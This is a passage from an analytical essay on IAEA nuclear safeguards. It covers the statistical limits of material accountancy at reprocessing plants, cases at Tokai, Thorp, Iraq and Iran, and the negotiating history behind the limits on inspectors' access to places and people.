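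| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Goal for detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium as metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days | One month |
| The same materials as oxides or other unirradiated compounds | As above | 1 to 3 weeks | One month |
| The same materials in used fuel | As above | 1 to 3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched, natural or depleted uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 (or 10 tonnes of natural or 20 tonnes of depleted uranium) | 3 to 12 months | One year |

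*Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* gives the rule that detection times should roughly match conversion times. For metal they do not, because a state could finish a bomb's metal parts in ten days, while the goal allows inspectors a month to detect the diversion. The conversion times assume that the state has already built the necessary workshops, practised with substitute materials and tested all the other components of the bomb. They also leave out transport and final assembly. Most states would be slower, but a government that had planned a diversion for years might well meet those assumptions.

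Some critics also think the significant quantities are too high. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium, and weapon designs have improved since 1945. In the 1990s Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued that a state could make a small nuclear explosive with much less material than the significant quantities, and that the IAEA should lower them.

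The IAEA's significant quantity is a planning figure that includes the material a state would lose during conversion and manufacture, so it is not meant to equal the contents of a bomb. This answers the comparison with Nagasaki, but it is less convincing against the claim about modern designs, because a skilled state might need less than a significant quantity even after its losses. Lowering the figure would require inspectors to look for smaller amounts of missing material without making measurements more exact, and at a large plant inexact measurement is the more serious problem.

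### What a 1% error can hide

If a plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it with an uncertainty of 1%, the standard deviation, which describes the typical size of the error, is 80 kg. The MUF of 10 kg in the example above exceeded one significant quantity, but at this plant it would not be evidence of missing plutonium, because errors several times as large are normal.

The IAEA therefore needs a threshold above which it treats the MUF as a possible loss. In the 1970s the Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation, a panel of outside experts, recommended a 90% to 95% chance of detecting a diversion and a false alarm rate of no more than 5%. If measurement errors follow a normal distribution and nothing is missing, the MUF will exceed 1.645 standard deviations in 5% of years. At this plant, that puts the threshold at about 132 kg.

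If somebody takes exactly 132 kg, the measured figure is as likely to fall below the threshold as above it, so the alarm sounds only half the time. For a 95% chance of detection, the loss has to exceed the threshold by another 1.645 standard deviations, which brings the total to about 3.3. For this plant that is about 264 kg, or 33 significant quantities.

Smaller losses are much harder to detect. If the operator took 40 kg, enough for five bombs by the IAEA's reckoning, the chance of an alarm would be about 13%. If it took 8 kg, the chance would be about 6%, barely more than the 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing is missing. To detect a loss of 8 kg reliably from a yearly balance, the operator would need to measure its plutonium with an uncertainty of about 0.03%.

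Marvin Miller of MIT made this argument in 1990 about the reprocessing plant that Japan was planning at Rokkasho, which was to handle 800 tonnes of used fuel a year. He calculated that, with the 1% error the IAEA then expected at such plants, a yearly balance could detect a loss with 95% confidence only if it was at least 246 kg of plutonium. His figure is slightly lower than the one above because Rokkasho would separate a little less than 8,000 kg of plutonium a year.

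Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman revisited the calculation almost 25 years later in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (2014). They found no sign of progress on the central number, the IAEA's expected uncertainty for a reprocessing plant, which was still 1% in 2001.

The agency knew about the problem. For some years it used a relaxed standard, the accountancy verification goal, based on what measurements at a given plant could detect. Lyman points out that this goal was missing from the revised inspection criteria of 1991. He allows that dropping it could be seen as an attempt to raise standards, but suspects that it also hid an embarrassing number.

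The critics are right that a yearly balance at a large reprocessing plant cannot reliably detect the loss of one significant quantity. How much this matters depends partly on how cautious governments are. A state that diverts plutonium cannot know in advance whether that year's measurement errors will hide the loss or exaggerate it. Some governments might find a 13% chance of being caught intolerable, especially if they have a large civil nuclear industry to lose.

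The problem also affects few plants. Kuperman and colleagues counted about 25 relevant enrichment, reprocessing and fuel-making plants, some of them in nuclear-weapon states, whereas the IAEA has well over a thousand facilities and other locations under safeguards. Most of the 25 were enrichment plants, which in normal operation contain nothing that could go straight into a bomb. The yearly balance is weakest at a handful of sites that handle separated plutonium, where a successful diverter would also have the least work left to make a bomb.

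Lyman cares about a single significant quantity mainly because of theft. A state that wants an arsenal may prefer to build its own hidden plant. For a terrorist group with inside help, 8 kg could be enough, and the group would not care about sanctions. The IAEA has no formal authority over such theft, which is each state's responsibility, but the operator would use much the same accounts to look for it.

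### Discrepancies at Tokai and Thorp

Japan's nuclear site at Tokai shows how long it can take to explain a discrepancy. A plant there that made mixed-oxide fuel, a blend of plutonium and uranium oxides, opened in 1988. Its operators soon noticed that an unusual amount of powder was sticking to the inside of the gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets in which staff handle plutonium. They worked with the Los Alamos laboratory to develop an instrument that could measure the powder in place, but its measurements had an uncertainty of about 15%.

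By 1994 the plant's MUF had reached about 69 kg of plutonium. Even if all of this was powder in the gloveboxes, a 15% measurement error on 69 kg is more than 10 kg, so the instrument could not rule out the loss of a significant quantity. The IAEA wanted the company to cut the gloveboxes open and measure the powder directly. The company refused until the Nuclear Control Institute, a campaign group in Washington, made the discrepancy public that year. The company then shut the plant, recovered the powder and installed new equipment, which cost $100 million. In November 1996 it announced that the MUF had fallen below 10 kg.

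Most of the plutonium had therefore been in the building all along, and Lyman doesn't claim that anyone stole any. He objects to the delay. The goal was detection within a month, but the explanation came more than two years after the public heard of the problem. The agency had correctly noticed that the accounts did not balance and had asked for the right remedy, but it could not make the company cut open its equipment.

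Tokai's older reprocessing plant had a different problem. When used fuel arrives at such a plant, nobody can accurately measure the plutonium in it until the fuel is dissolved, so the accounts rely on the reactor operator's estimate. In January 2003 Japan admitted that, since 1977, the plant had measured 206 kg less plutonium than the reactor operators had estimated. The difference was nearly 3% of the total, or about 25 significant quantities.

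A few months later Japan revised the unexplained amount to 59 kg, still about seven significant quantities. According to the new figures, 106 kg had gone into liquid waste, 12 kg remained in the metal casings of the fuel, and 29 kg had decayed into americium. These explanations were plausible, but Lyman doubted that anyone could know the amounts so precisely, because waste and fuel casings are among the hardest things to measure.

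Plutonium did leave the process at Thorp, a reprocessing plant at Sellafield in England. In 2005 the operator discovered that a broken pipe had been leaking dissolved fuel inside the plant. The leaked liquid contained about 19 tonnes of uranium and 190 kg of plutonium. The leak was at one of the tanks where the plant made its first accurate measurement of incoming fuel, yet nobody noticed the growing loss for eight months. Britain is a nuclear-weapon state, but Euratom, the European Union's nuclear inspectorate, applied safeguards at Thorp with the same goal as the IAEA, which was to detect the loss of one significant quantity within a month.

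Accountancy worked in the sense that the safeguards department noticed the loss before the safety staff, who had several faulty instruments. But 190 kg is about 24 significant quantities, and if somebody had been removing the plutonium, eight months would have been ample time to make it into weapons.

### More frequent balances, and cameras

One remedy is to close the balance more often. If a plant that processes 8,000 kg a year does so every week, only about 154 kg passes through between balances. A 1% error is then about 1.5 kg, and 3.3 times that is about 5 kg, which is less than a significant quantity. Miller showed that weekly balances could, in principle, detect the sudden loss of 8 kg. The IAEA calls such frequent balancing near-real-time accountancy, and it expects operators to supply the data almost as soon as they collect them.

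But a full inventory of a large plant takes about a week, so a plant could not do one every week and still operate. The operator instead has to estimate the plutonium in tanks and pipes while the process continues. These estimates add errors that the calculation above leaves out.

More frequent balances also produce more false alarms. With a 5% false alarm rate, testing a plant's books 52 times a year would produce two or three alarms on average even if nothing were missing. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms but make small losses harder to detect. Lyman argues that people accept frequent false alarms at airports for the sake of security and should accept them at plutonium plants too. Kuperman and colleagues, who include Lyman, add that alarms interrupt production, and that operators who hear too many have ignored them or even switched the system off. A false alarm is also diplomatically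 awkward for the IAEA because it raises the suspicion that a government has broken a treaty.

A state could also divert material slowly, taking 8 kg over a year at about 150 grams a week, a tenth of the weekly error. If the weekly errors are random, they partly cancel when added up. The standard deviation for the whole year is then only about 11 kg, and the plant could reliably detect a total loss of about 37 kg. But if an instrument reads 1% too high or too low every week, the errors add up to 80 kg again. At Tokai's fuel plant, biased measurements of this kind contributed to the 15% uncertainty.

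Thorp is a discouraging example of near-real-time accountancy in practice. Its operator and Euratom told an IAEA symposium in 2001 that the system was "fully operational". After the leak, the operator said in its review that the accounts were meant to provide overall balances, not to track material closer to real time. Lyman calls the earlier claim a bluff. The episode is a reason to distrust descriptions of a system by the people who run it, though one plant's failure doesn't prove that the method is unsound.

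The IAEA also uses what it calls containment and surveillance, such as seals and cameras. At reprocessing plants it can seal tanks of plutonium solution and point cameras at the pools of used fuel and at the route to the machine that chops it up. A thief would have to evade the cameras as well as hide the loss in the material balance, so the 264 kg in the example should not be read as the amount a state could simply carry away.

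Kuperman and colleagues accept that these measures are useful but say they cannot replace better accounting, because seals and cameras cannot cover all the pipes, valves and pumps in a reprocessing plant. A camera can show that nobody approached a tank, but not that the tank holds as much plutonium as the operator claims. When a camera fails, the agency has to go back to measuring, with the errors that the camera was supposed to make up for.

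Engineers could reduce some of these difficulties by designing plants with inspection in mind, for example by leaving fewer places for powder to collect. Commercial secrecy also hinders inspections. In 2004 inspectors found much of Brazil's enrichment plant at Resende behind walls and coverings, which Brazil said were there to protect its technology. Brazil and the IAEA reached an agreement later that year.

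The agency now also allows less intensive inspections of declared plants where it has concluded that a state has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. It reasons that the state would need a hidden site to turn diverted material into a weapon. Kuperman and colleagues object that this assumes both that the IAEA would find every hidden site and that nobody would send the material to another country. These assumptions are too uncertain to justify doing without good accounts.

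None of these replies shows that the accounts alone can meet the goal of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity at a large reprocessing plant. The IAEA can reasonably make the more modest claim that a state diverting material would have to get past several different checks at once and could not be sure of succeeding.

### Iran's uranium since June 2025

The problem in Iran is almost the reverse of the one at Rokkasho, because inspectors had a very good figure for the country's most sensitive uranium and then lost track of the uranium itself. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), a report to the agency's Board dated 4 June, puts the stock at 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% on 13 June 2025, the day Israel began its attacks. The figure is partly an estimate, based on Iran's declarations and on how its plants had been running,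 but inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of it. The unverified 8 kg contains less than 5 kg of uranium-235, about a fifth of a significant quantity.

At 60% enrichment, a significant quantity is 25 kg divided by 0.6, or 41.7 kg of uranium. The stock amounts to about 10.6 significant quantities, or slightly less if some of it is below 60%. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, gave nearly the same figure, saying the stock could allow Iran to build as many as ten bombs, according to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*. He added that this did not mean Iran had a bomb.

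Iran also had about 6,000 kg of uranium enriched up to 5%. This stock weighs almost fourteen times as much as the 60% stock but amounts to at most about four significant quantities, because little of it is uranium-235 and the threshold for low-enriched uranium is three times as high.

Before the attacks, inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost daily. The visits stopped when the bombing began, and by the end of June 2025 the agency had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. In September Grossi and Iran's foreign minister signed an agreement in Cairo that led to some visits to undamaged sites, but Iran ended the agreement in November. By then the agency had reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge of the material at the damaged sites. Iran's safeguards agreement still requires it to send the IAEA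 a special report on what has happened to the material and the plants.

Satellite images have given the agency only hints. In February 2026 it reported regular vehicle traffic around the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60%. The images could not show whether the vehicles carried uranium, and Iran refused the inspection that might have shown whether they did. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again at the end of that month.

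A diplomatic solution seemed possible for a few weeks. According to Tabnak, an Iranian news site that published a Persian version of the IAEA's November 2026 report, the American and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum on 17 June. It outlined a final agreement under which Iran could dilute its enriched uranium on site while the IAEA watched. President Trump declared the memorandum dead on 8 July.

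In that November report, the latest of 2026, Grossi wrote that the agency had lost continuity of knowledge of Iran's highly enriched uranium more than a year earlier. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that inspectors also do not know where 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium is. The agency aims to detect a loss of highly enriched uranium within one month, and seventeen months had passed since it lost continuity of knowledge.

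Iran argues that it cannot allow normal inspections while the American president threatens to bomb its nuclear sites again. It also accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for their attacks. The IAEA replies that nothing entitles a state to suspend its safeguards agreement, but says it is willing to consider Iran's safety concerns. Iran let inspectors into the Bushehr power station in September, which suggests that it is choosing which sites to show.

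The uranium may not have moved. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* judged it likely that the 60% stock had survived the strikes of June 2025. The Times of Israel's *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity* reports that, a year after the strikes, Grossi spoke of a "widespread impression" that the stock was still near an enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors have never seen that plant. They were due to visit on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing started, and the agency does not know exactly where the plant is. These guesses about the stock may be good, but they cannot be entered in the accounts.

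If inspectors return, they may never learn everything that happened while they were away, as Georgia Tech warns, but they may not need to in order to account for the declared stock. Uranium cannot be copied, so if they find all 440.9 kg and confirm its enrichment, they will know that none of it is in a bomb, wherever it was kept in the meantime. A shortfall would be harder to interpret than at an ordinary plant, because the bombing might have burst some containers or buried them beyond reach. Even a complete count would not show whether Iran had enriched other uranium while inspectors were away. The agency has had no access since February 2021 to the workshops where Iran makes and assembles centrifuges, and it cannot tell how many the country now has.

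## The bargain that limited inspectors to declared material, and what it missed

The problem of undeclared uranium long predates the Iranian dispute and goes back to the terms on which industrial countries agreed to inspection at the start of the 1970s. Those countries helped decide how much inspectors would see, and they were willing to accept a count of nuclear material at agreed points in a plant. On this account, the IAEA tracks fissile material partly because it is scarce and partly because governments would accept having it tracked.

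### From single reactors to whole countries

The IAEA's Statute, which opened for signature in October 1956, offered inspectors wider powers than they have usually had since. It entitled them to "access at all times to all places and data", and to any person whose job involved safeguarded materials, equipment or facilities. The agency could approve or reject reactor designs and require a state to deposit surplus plutonium with it. Safeguards were also supposed to ensure that no state used "information" from the agency for military purposes, though the Statute includes no method for inspectors to check this.

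Governments could agree because these powers would affect few of their activities. The powers applied to projects the agency supported and to other arrangements where the parties asked for safeguards. The founders expected the agency to hold a stock of nuclear material and supply it to members, so a state that disliked the conditions could decline the help. Bytchkov and Carlson point out in *Conceptualisation in the IAEA safeguards system and the formation of safeguards culture* that the rights also have no effect until the agency and a state write them into a safeguards agreement.

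The first rules, in 1961, covered small research reactors. The agency added large reactors in 1964, reprocessing plants in 1966, and, in 1968, plants that convert uranium or make fuel. An agreement under these rules applied to particular items, such as a reactor that one country had sold to another. Any plutonium from that reactor also came under safeguards, but the buyer could run other plants that no inspector visited.

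States promised not to use the safeguarded items "to further any military purpose", but this promise was hard to check. As Bytchkov and Carlson note, the phrase could cover depleted uranium ammunition, naval reactors, or a research reactor that tested materials for the armed forces. Nobody had listed the signs by which an inspector might recognise all such uses. Checking whether the fuel was still there was much easier, so inspectors had a practical reason to concentrate on material even before the larger industrial states bargained over the rules.

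The NPT then changed who would be inspected by requiring safeguards on all peaceful nuclear material. Inspectors would now enter plants in West Germany and Japan, whose companies hoped to compete with American, British and French firms that had no such obligation.

### What West Germany and Japan wanted

The IAEA's Board set up a committee in April 1970 to write a model agreement for these countries, and it needed 82 sessions. Werner Ungerer represented West Germany in Vienna at the time. In *Safeguards*, a set of negotiators' recollections from 1971, he describes a group of states with significant nuclear industries that had signed the treaty but would not ratify it until the inspection terms satisfied them. States with hardly any nuclear industry had less at stake and would have been content with the existing rules. He thought a number of countries might never have ratified if the talks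 had failed.

The industrial states feared that inspection would hold back their nuclear industries while the nuclear-weapon states' industries went uninspected. The agency's earlier rules, reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), already required it to protect commercial and industrial secrets. But inspectors could still see those secrets under the rules, and the industrial states also wanted limits on where inspectors could go and what they could ask for.

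The IAEA's model agreement, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually known by its document number, INFCIRC/153, gave states these protections. On routine inspections, inspectors have access only to the plant's records and to "strategic points", places agreed in advance where measurements or cameras can follow the flow of material. The agency may ask for only the minimum information it needs. A state can keep a sensitive design on its own premises and let the agency read it there. It can also object to a particular inspector and send officials to accompany the ones it accepts.

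The agreement also caps the time inspectors may spend on routine visits. For reactors, the cap is 50 inspector-days a year for each reactor in the country, or one-sixth of the agreement's 300-day working year. For a plant that handles plutonium, the cap is 30 inspector-days multiplied by the square root of the number of kilograms it holds or processes in a year, whichever is greater, but never less than 450 inspector-days. A plant with four times as much plutonium can therefore receive only twice as much inspection. The plant in the earlier example, which separates 8,000 kg a year, can receive at most about 2,700 inspector-days, equivalent to nine inspectors working full time.

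Ryukichi Imai of the Japan Atomic Power Company, who attended much of the negotiation, gave a more principled defence of these limits. He wanted safeguards to deter governments from diverting material and saw no need to catch them in the act. In his view, inspection should not resemble espionage or "Big Brother's watch over everybody's shoulder". He proposed dividing the fuel cycle into blocks and measuring what passed between them, so that the work inside each block could remain private. He also doubted that occasional human observations were the most reliable evidence. He thought statistics on the flow of material were more objective, and the agency could apply them to every country in the same way.

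Imai's preference for numbers suited a company with secrets to protect, but there was also a good argument for it. Two inspectors who weigh the same drum of uranium should get nearly the same answer, whichever country it is in. They might well disagree about whether an engineer was being evasive, and a government could plausibly complain that inspectors had treated its engineers more harshly than its neighbour's.

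The Soviet Union accepted the limits too. I. P. Morokhov, its representative on the Board, praised the committee for respecting the sovereign rights of states and for restricting the agency to the minimum of data. The bargaining continued after the committee finished because West Germany belonged to Euratom, which had to negotiate a separate agreement with the IAEA. Euratom had its own inspectors, and in February 1972 the CIA (1972) reported that West German industrialists wanted IAEA staff only to verify the European findings. They feared that more rigorous inspection would disadvantage them against countries such as France, which was not part of the talks. West Germany ratified the NPT in 1975 and Japan in 1976.

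### Why inspectors do not have to prove intent

The model agreement defines the objective of safeguards as "the timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" from peaceful activities. It calls accountancy "a safeguards measure of fundamental importance" and treats seals and cameras as complementary. The technical result of an inspection is a statement of how much material is unaccounted for in each part of a plant, with a margin of error.

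An early draft had made this measurement the objective. According to an American study of the negotiations that Bytchkov and Carlson quote, the committee preferred the broader aim of detecting diversion because inspectors could also do that by means other than accounting. For instance, a broken seal might reveal a diversion before anyone had finished the year's accounting.

Under the definition, inspectors are to detect diversion to nuclear weapons, to other nuclear explosives or "for purposes unknown". The last phrase means they don't have to prove what missing material was used for. Suppose 10 kg of plutonium has disappeared from a store, and the loss is too large to be a measurement error. Inspectors only have to establish that the plutonium is gone and that the state has not accounted for it. To prove that it went into a bomb, they would need to find the workshop, the orders or somebody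 who had taken part. The Board can also act if the agency is "not able to verify that there has been no diversion", so a state cannot prevent the Board from acting by refusing to explain.

People's testimony would matter most for establishing intent. Bytchkov and Carlson observe that past proof of a weapons programme came from a state's admission, as in Libya and Romania, or from documents and other evidence, as in Iraq. An inspectorate that had to wait for such proof would often be too late, and it would depend on people with strong reasons to lie. Johnston and Maerli (2003), in *International vs. Domestic Nuclear Safeguards*, point out that plant staff who hide a violation will often be acting on their government's orders. Unlike an employee who steals from the plant, they may see this as loyalty.

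The wording helps only when inspectors know that the material exists. If a state has never declared its uranium, that uranium can't show up as missing from the accounts, so inspectors have nothing to ask the state to explain.

### Iraq's undeclared programme

Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement from 1972. Its main nuclear research centre was at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, where it had research reactors from the Soviet Union and France and some highly enriched uranium to fuel them. In June 1981 Israel bombed the largest reactor, Osirak, before it started operating. *INFCIRC 153 After 25 Years* (1997) says the attack led people to ask whether inspectors would have noticed any misuse of the reactor in time, and that Americans who had recently worked as IAEA inspectors publicly joined the debate.

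The debate was about a plant that Iraq had declared, but during the 1980s Iraq also developed ways of enriching uranium without declaring them. Its main method was electromagnetic separation, which uses large magnets to bend beams of uranium atoms so that the two isotopes land in different places. The Manhattan Project had used this method at Oak Ridge, and much of the technical detail was public. Iraq also worked on centrifuges, with parts and advice from foreign suppliers. Some of the secret work took place at Tuwaitha, in buildings close to those that inspectors visited, and Iraq began building larger enrichment plants elsewhere.

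IAEA inspectors meanwhile visited Tuwaitha about twice a year and correctly found that the declared reactor fuel was where it should have been. They had no routine right to enter the neighbouring buildings, because these were not strategic points. The uranium in the secret programme had never appeared in the accounts they checked.

The model agreement did let the agency request a special inspection, with access to additional places or information, if it considered a state's information inadequate. It first had to consult the state and obtain its agreement, though the Board could demand urgent action if the state refused. The agency had never used this power to search for a hidden plant. It also lacked its own satellite images and a regular supply of intelligence, which might have helped it decide where to look.

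Bytchkov and Carlson attribute part of the failure to a belief, widely held among safeguards specialists, that states would not tolerate inspectors anywhere except declared sites. The agency's duty to safeguard all peaceful nuclear material extended to material that a state should have declared but had not. But nobody had developed methods for finding such material, and the agency's workload was growing fast. For these reasons, the agency had stayed within narrower limits than its agreement required.

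Inspectors uncovered the programme after Iraq lost the Gulf War in early 1991 and the UN Security Council ordered it to let them go wherever they asked. They also learned that, after invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq had started a crash programme to extract the highly enriched uranium from its declared fuel and make a single bomb before the inspectors could raise the alarm. The war interrupted this work.

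The crash programme supports the scarcity argument, even though safeguards failed in this episode. After years of secret work, Iraq had thousands of trained staff and several enrichment methods, but it had not produced enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb, and the quickest source was the fuel that inspectors were already counting.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reviews the wider record and finds that safeguards built around declared facilities repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. In each of those cases, the weapons programme was discovered or abandoned before it produced a bomb. Routine inspection contributed little to that outcome, which in Iraq required a war.

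### Looking for what states have not declared

The agency began by making fuller use of its existing powers. In 1992 the Board confirmed that special inspections could extend to undeclared sites. It also asked states to submit the design of a new plant as soon as they decided to build it, instead of shortly before nuclear material arrived. In 1993 North Korea refused a special inspection of two sites. The agency had the legal power to inspect them but could not force North Korea to let inspectors in.

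A programme of reforms that began the same year introduced environmental sampling. Plants that process uranium or plutonium release tiny particles, which settle on floors, equipment and clothing. Inspectors wipe surfaces with cotton cloths and send the cloths to specialised laboratories, where technicians look for particles of nuclear material and measure their isotopes. A uranium oxide particle a thousandth of a millimetre across weighs about five trillionths of a gram but contains roughly ten billion uranium atoms, enough to tell reactor-grade uranium from weapons-grade.

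Sampling can expose a false declaration even when accountancy finds every declared kilogram present. If an operator says a plant has never enriched uranium beyond 5%, a few particles at 60% contradict this. But the particles can't show how much uranium the plant produced, and they may have come from somewhere else. In 2003 inspectors found particles of highly enriched uranium at Iranian centrifuge sites. Iran said they had arrived on second-hand equipment, and later tests of Pakistani components largely supported this. Inspectors also have to get close to a hidden plant before they can wipe its walls for particles.

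The larger change was the Additional Protocol, which governments negotiated in 1996 and 1997. Each state can choose whether to accept it. Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck (2010), in *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)*, examined whether the agency already had the authority for many of the new measures and found that governments had given this question "relatively little debate". Lawyers have argued about the question since, and Arms Control Law's *Additional Protocol Negotiating History* (2014) cites the study in support of a narrower reading of the agency's older powers.

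A state with a protocol declares much more than nuclear material. It describes every building on its nuclear sites and reports its uranium mines, its exports of specialised nuclear equipment and the factories that make parts such as centrifuge rotors. It also outlines its plans for the next ten years. It must declare government-backed research on the fuel cycle even if the research uses no nuclear material. The state now has to report a laboratory that spins empty centrifuges, which would never have appeared in the accounts.

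This is the closest that ordinary safeguards come to tracking knowledge, but the state reports projects and places rather than the people who work there. The protocol excludes theoretical and basic scientific research, so it does not apply to most university physicists. The required research declarations also cover only the fuel cycle, so they would not include a team that designs the explosive parts of a bomb without handling nuclear material.

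Under the protocol, inspectors can check the declarations through "complementary access". They normally give 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already on site for another inspection. On a nuclear site, they may ask to see any building to make sure that it contains no undeclared material. At most other places, they need a question or inconsistency to resolve. They can look around, take environmental samples, use radiation detectors and examine certain records. The state may conceal commercial secrets or sensitive equipment as long as the inspectors can still answer their question. The protocol also forbids the agency to check declarations mechanically or systematically, evidently because the concerns of 1970 remained.

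With so much more information, the agency moved from assessing each plant separately to considering all of a country's nuclear activities and capabilities together. The IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014) calls this the state-level concept. Evaluators work out how the state could obtain material for a bomb and decide which steps they most need to detect. For example, a country with power reactors but no reprocessing plant would have to build one secretly to extract the plutonium, so evaluators would look for signs of one in trade records, satellite images and published research, as well as in the accounts of used fuel.

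By 2014 the agency had individual plans for 53 states. Some governments were uneasy about the concept, so the agency held six technical meetings that year to answer their questions. It assured them that the concept created no new rights or obligations and that accountancy would "remain at the core" of safeguards. Bytchkov and Carlson welcome the greater role of expert judgement but acknowledge that it makes equal treatment harder to demonstrate. Imai had wanted uniform, objective procedures to avoid this problem.

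Baker finds no known major failure where a state had both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol in force. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because few states are known to have attempted a serious violation under any of the nuclear treaties Baker studied, and a programme that stayed hidden would not appear in the record. The states most likely to cheat may also decline to accept a protocol. To find undeclared sites, the IAEA still depends heavily on tips from national intelligence agencies, which choose what to share.

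### Whether inspectors may question people

The reforms gave inspectors access to more places and documents, but they did not restore the access to people that the Statute had promised.

| Text | Where inspectors may go | Right to question individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Statute (1956) | All places, as needed to safeguard a project or other arrangement | Access to anyone whose job involves safeguarded items |
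| Model comprehensive agreement (1971) | Strategic points on routine visits; other places through special inspections | None |
| Additional Protocol (1997) | Any building on a nuclear site, and other places under set conditions | None |
| State-level approach (from 2004) | No additional places | None |

The model agreement allows inspectors to examine records, measure material, check instruments, and use seals and cameras. They can also use "other objective methods" that have proved technically feasible, but an interview would not fit that phrase well. If a report is unclear, the agency asks the state to clarify it, and the state decides who will answer. In a special inspection, the agency can get additional information, possibly by talking to an engineer, but it has to arrange this with the state.

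In practice, inspectors talk to plant staff all the time because they need help understanding the plant and its records. But they depend on the operator's cooperation and cannot summon a particular engineer or insist on speaking to one alone. State officials are entitled to accompany inspectors, which would discourage most people from revealing secrets.

### Scarcity or consent

Both explanations predict that inspectors would count plutonium and highly enriched uranium, but they differ on the exceptions. If scarcity alone had determined the rules, the agency would watch all weapons-usable material and use any method that helped to find it. If the rules depended on what governments would accept, there should be gaps wherever influential states had something to protect.

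One such gap is that the model agreement lets a state remove nuclear material from safeguards for a military use that the NPT does not ban, such as fuelling a naval reactor. The state must tell the agency how much material is involved, and safeguards resume when it returns to peaceful use. Some submarines run on highly enriched uranium, which is as useful in a bomb as the same uranium in a civilian store. The exemption exists because the treaty bans nuclear explosives but not nuclear propulsion, and governments wanted to remain free to build nuclear-powered vessels.

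Scarcity also does not easily explain why the agency gave up its right of access to people. Plutonium was no easier to measure without witnesses in 1971 than in 1956, but the states under inspection had a stronger bargaining position. The 1956 rules were for countries that wanted the agency's help. By 1971 the agency's main supporters needed West Germany and Japan to ratify a treaty, and both could hold out for better terms. Imai's doubts about human observation offer a technical reason to prefer instruments, but they would not require the agency to give up a right it might occasionally need.

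The reforms after 1991 are weaker evidence for the political explanation. Governments accepted wider access after Iraq had embarrassed them, which suggests they could have accepted it earlier. But laboratories had also become better at analysing tiny particles, and commercial satellite images were about to become widely available, so inspectors in 1971 could not have used all the powers their successors received.

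Scarcity better explains why the bargaining was about material in the first place. The American consultants of 1946 chose uranium long before West German companies had any secrets to protect. The model agreement also directs inspectors to concentrate on the material a state could most readily turn into a weapon. Ungerer and Imai wanted limits on access, information and inspection time, but neither proposed that the agency count something else. When the agency later widened its search to research, factories and trade, it was still looking for signs that a state might be making undeclared plutonium or highly enriched uranium.

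The physical properties of the material therefore seem to explain what inspectors count, and the political bargain explains much of where they may look and whom they may question. In Iraq, inspectors counted the declared material correctly, but these limits kept them from finding the undeclared work. The limits were loosened most in Iraq after 1991, when inspectors could search almost anywhere and question the scientists. Iraq had just lost a war, and no state has accepted the same terms as part of its ordinary safeguards agreement.

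## The case for questioning and tracking scientists

Inspectors questioned Iraq's scientists after 1991, using a method that a few American researchers had recommended since the 1950s. These researchers did not object to physical counts, but they thought a determined government could usually hide another building or process. They also thought any large secret project would need people, and some of them might talk.

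### Informants, interviews and a register

*Inspection for Disarmament* (Melman, 1958) gave the fullest early account of the idea. Melman, an industrial engineer at Columbia University, was thinking mainly of missiles. He estimated that 200 to 400 large missiles could devastate any of the world's biggest countries, and that building them would take 40,000 to 80,000 person-years of work. A government would have to involve thousands of people, and a single defector could expose the project.

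Melman conceded that physical inspection has gaps. Factory workers often make parts without knowing what they are for, which makes a secret programme easier to hide. Inspectors can also be put off searching a site. One hidden arms workshop was inside a tannery that smelled so bad that the inspecting officers would not go in, though anyone who worked there could have told them about the workshop.

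His remedy was "inspection by the people". A treaty would oblige every citizen to report violations to an international inspectorate, which would protect informants and help them move abroad. The inspectorate would regularly post test letters to its own office to check that the government was not intercepting the mail. For Melman's study, polling organisations put the idea to people in six countries. Support for such a duty ranged from 54% in Britain to 86% in West Germany. The share who said they would report secret weapons-making themselves ranged from 50% in Britain to 83% in Japan.

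The poll is weaker evidence than it looks. Portnoy (1971), in *Arms Control Procedure*, points out that the question was about "someone" secretly making forbidden weapons, so some respondents may have pictured a criminal rather than their own government. None of the six countries polled was communist, and Melman doubted that the method would help much in the Soviet Union, where people could not safely dissent.

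Lewis Bohn of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, had proposed a more selective method in January 1956. He later called it knowledge detection, and Orlansky (1964) describes it in *An Assessment of Lie Detection Capability*, a study for the US Defense Department. Inspectors would regularly question some of the scientists, officers and politicians whose positions would let them know of a violation, probably choosing them at random and using lie detectors. If the answers were suspicious, inspectors would go to a particular site, so they would need fewer physical inspections. RAND's *Psychological inspection* (1960) describes the approach as looking for violations "in people, not in places".

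Orlansky saw two advantages in questioning people. They know about plans and intentions, which leave little physical evidence, and they may know about a new kind of weapon that nobody had thought of when the inspectors chose their instruments. The lie detector was the weak part of the scheme. American defence agencies had carried out about 200,000 examinations in ten years, but Orlansky could not find acceptable data on how often they were right.

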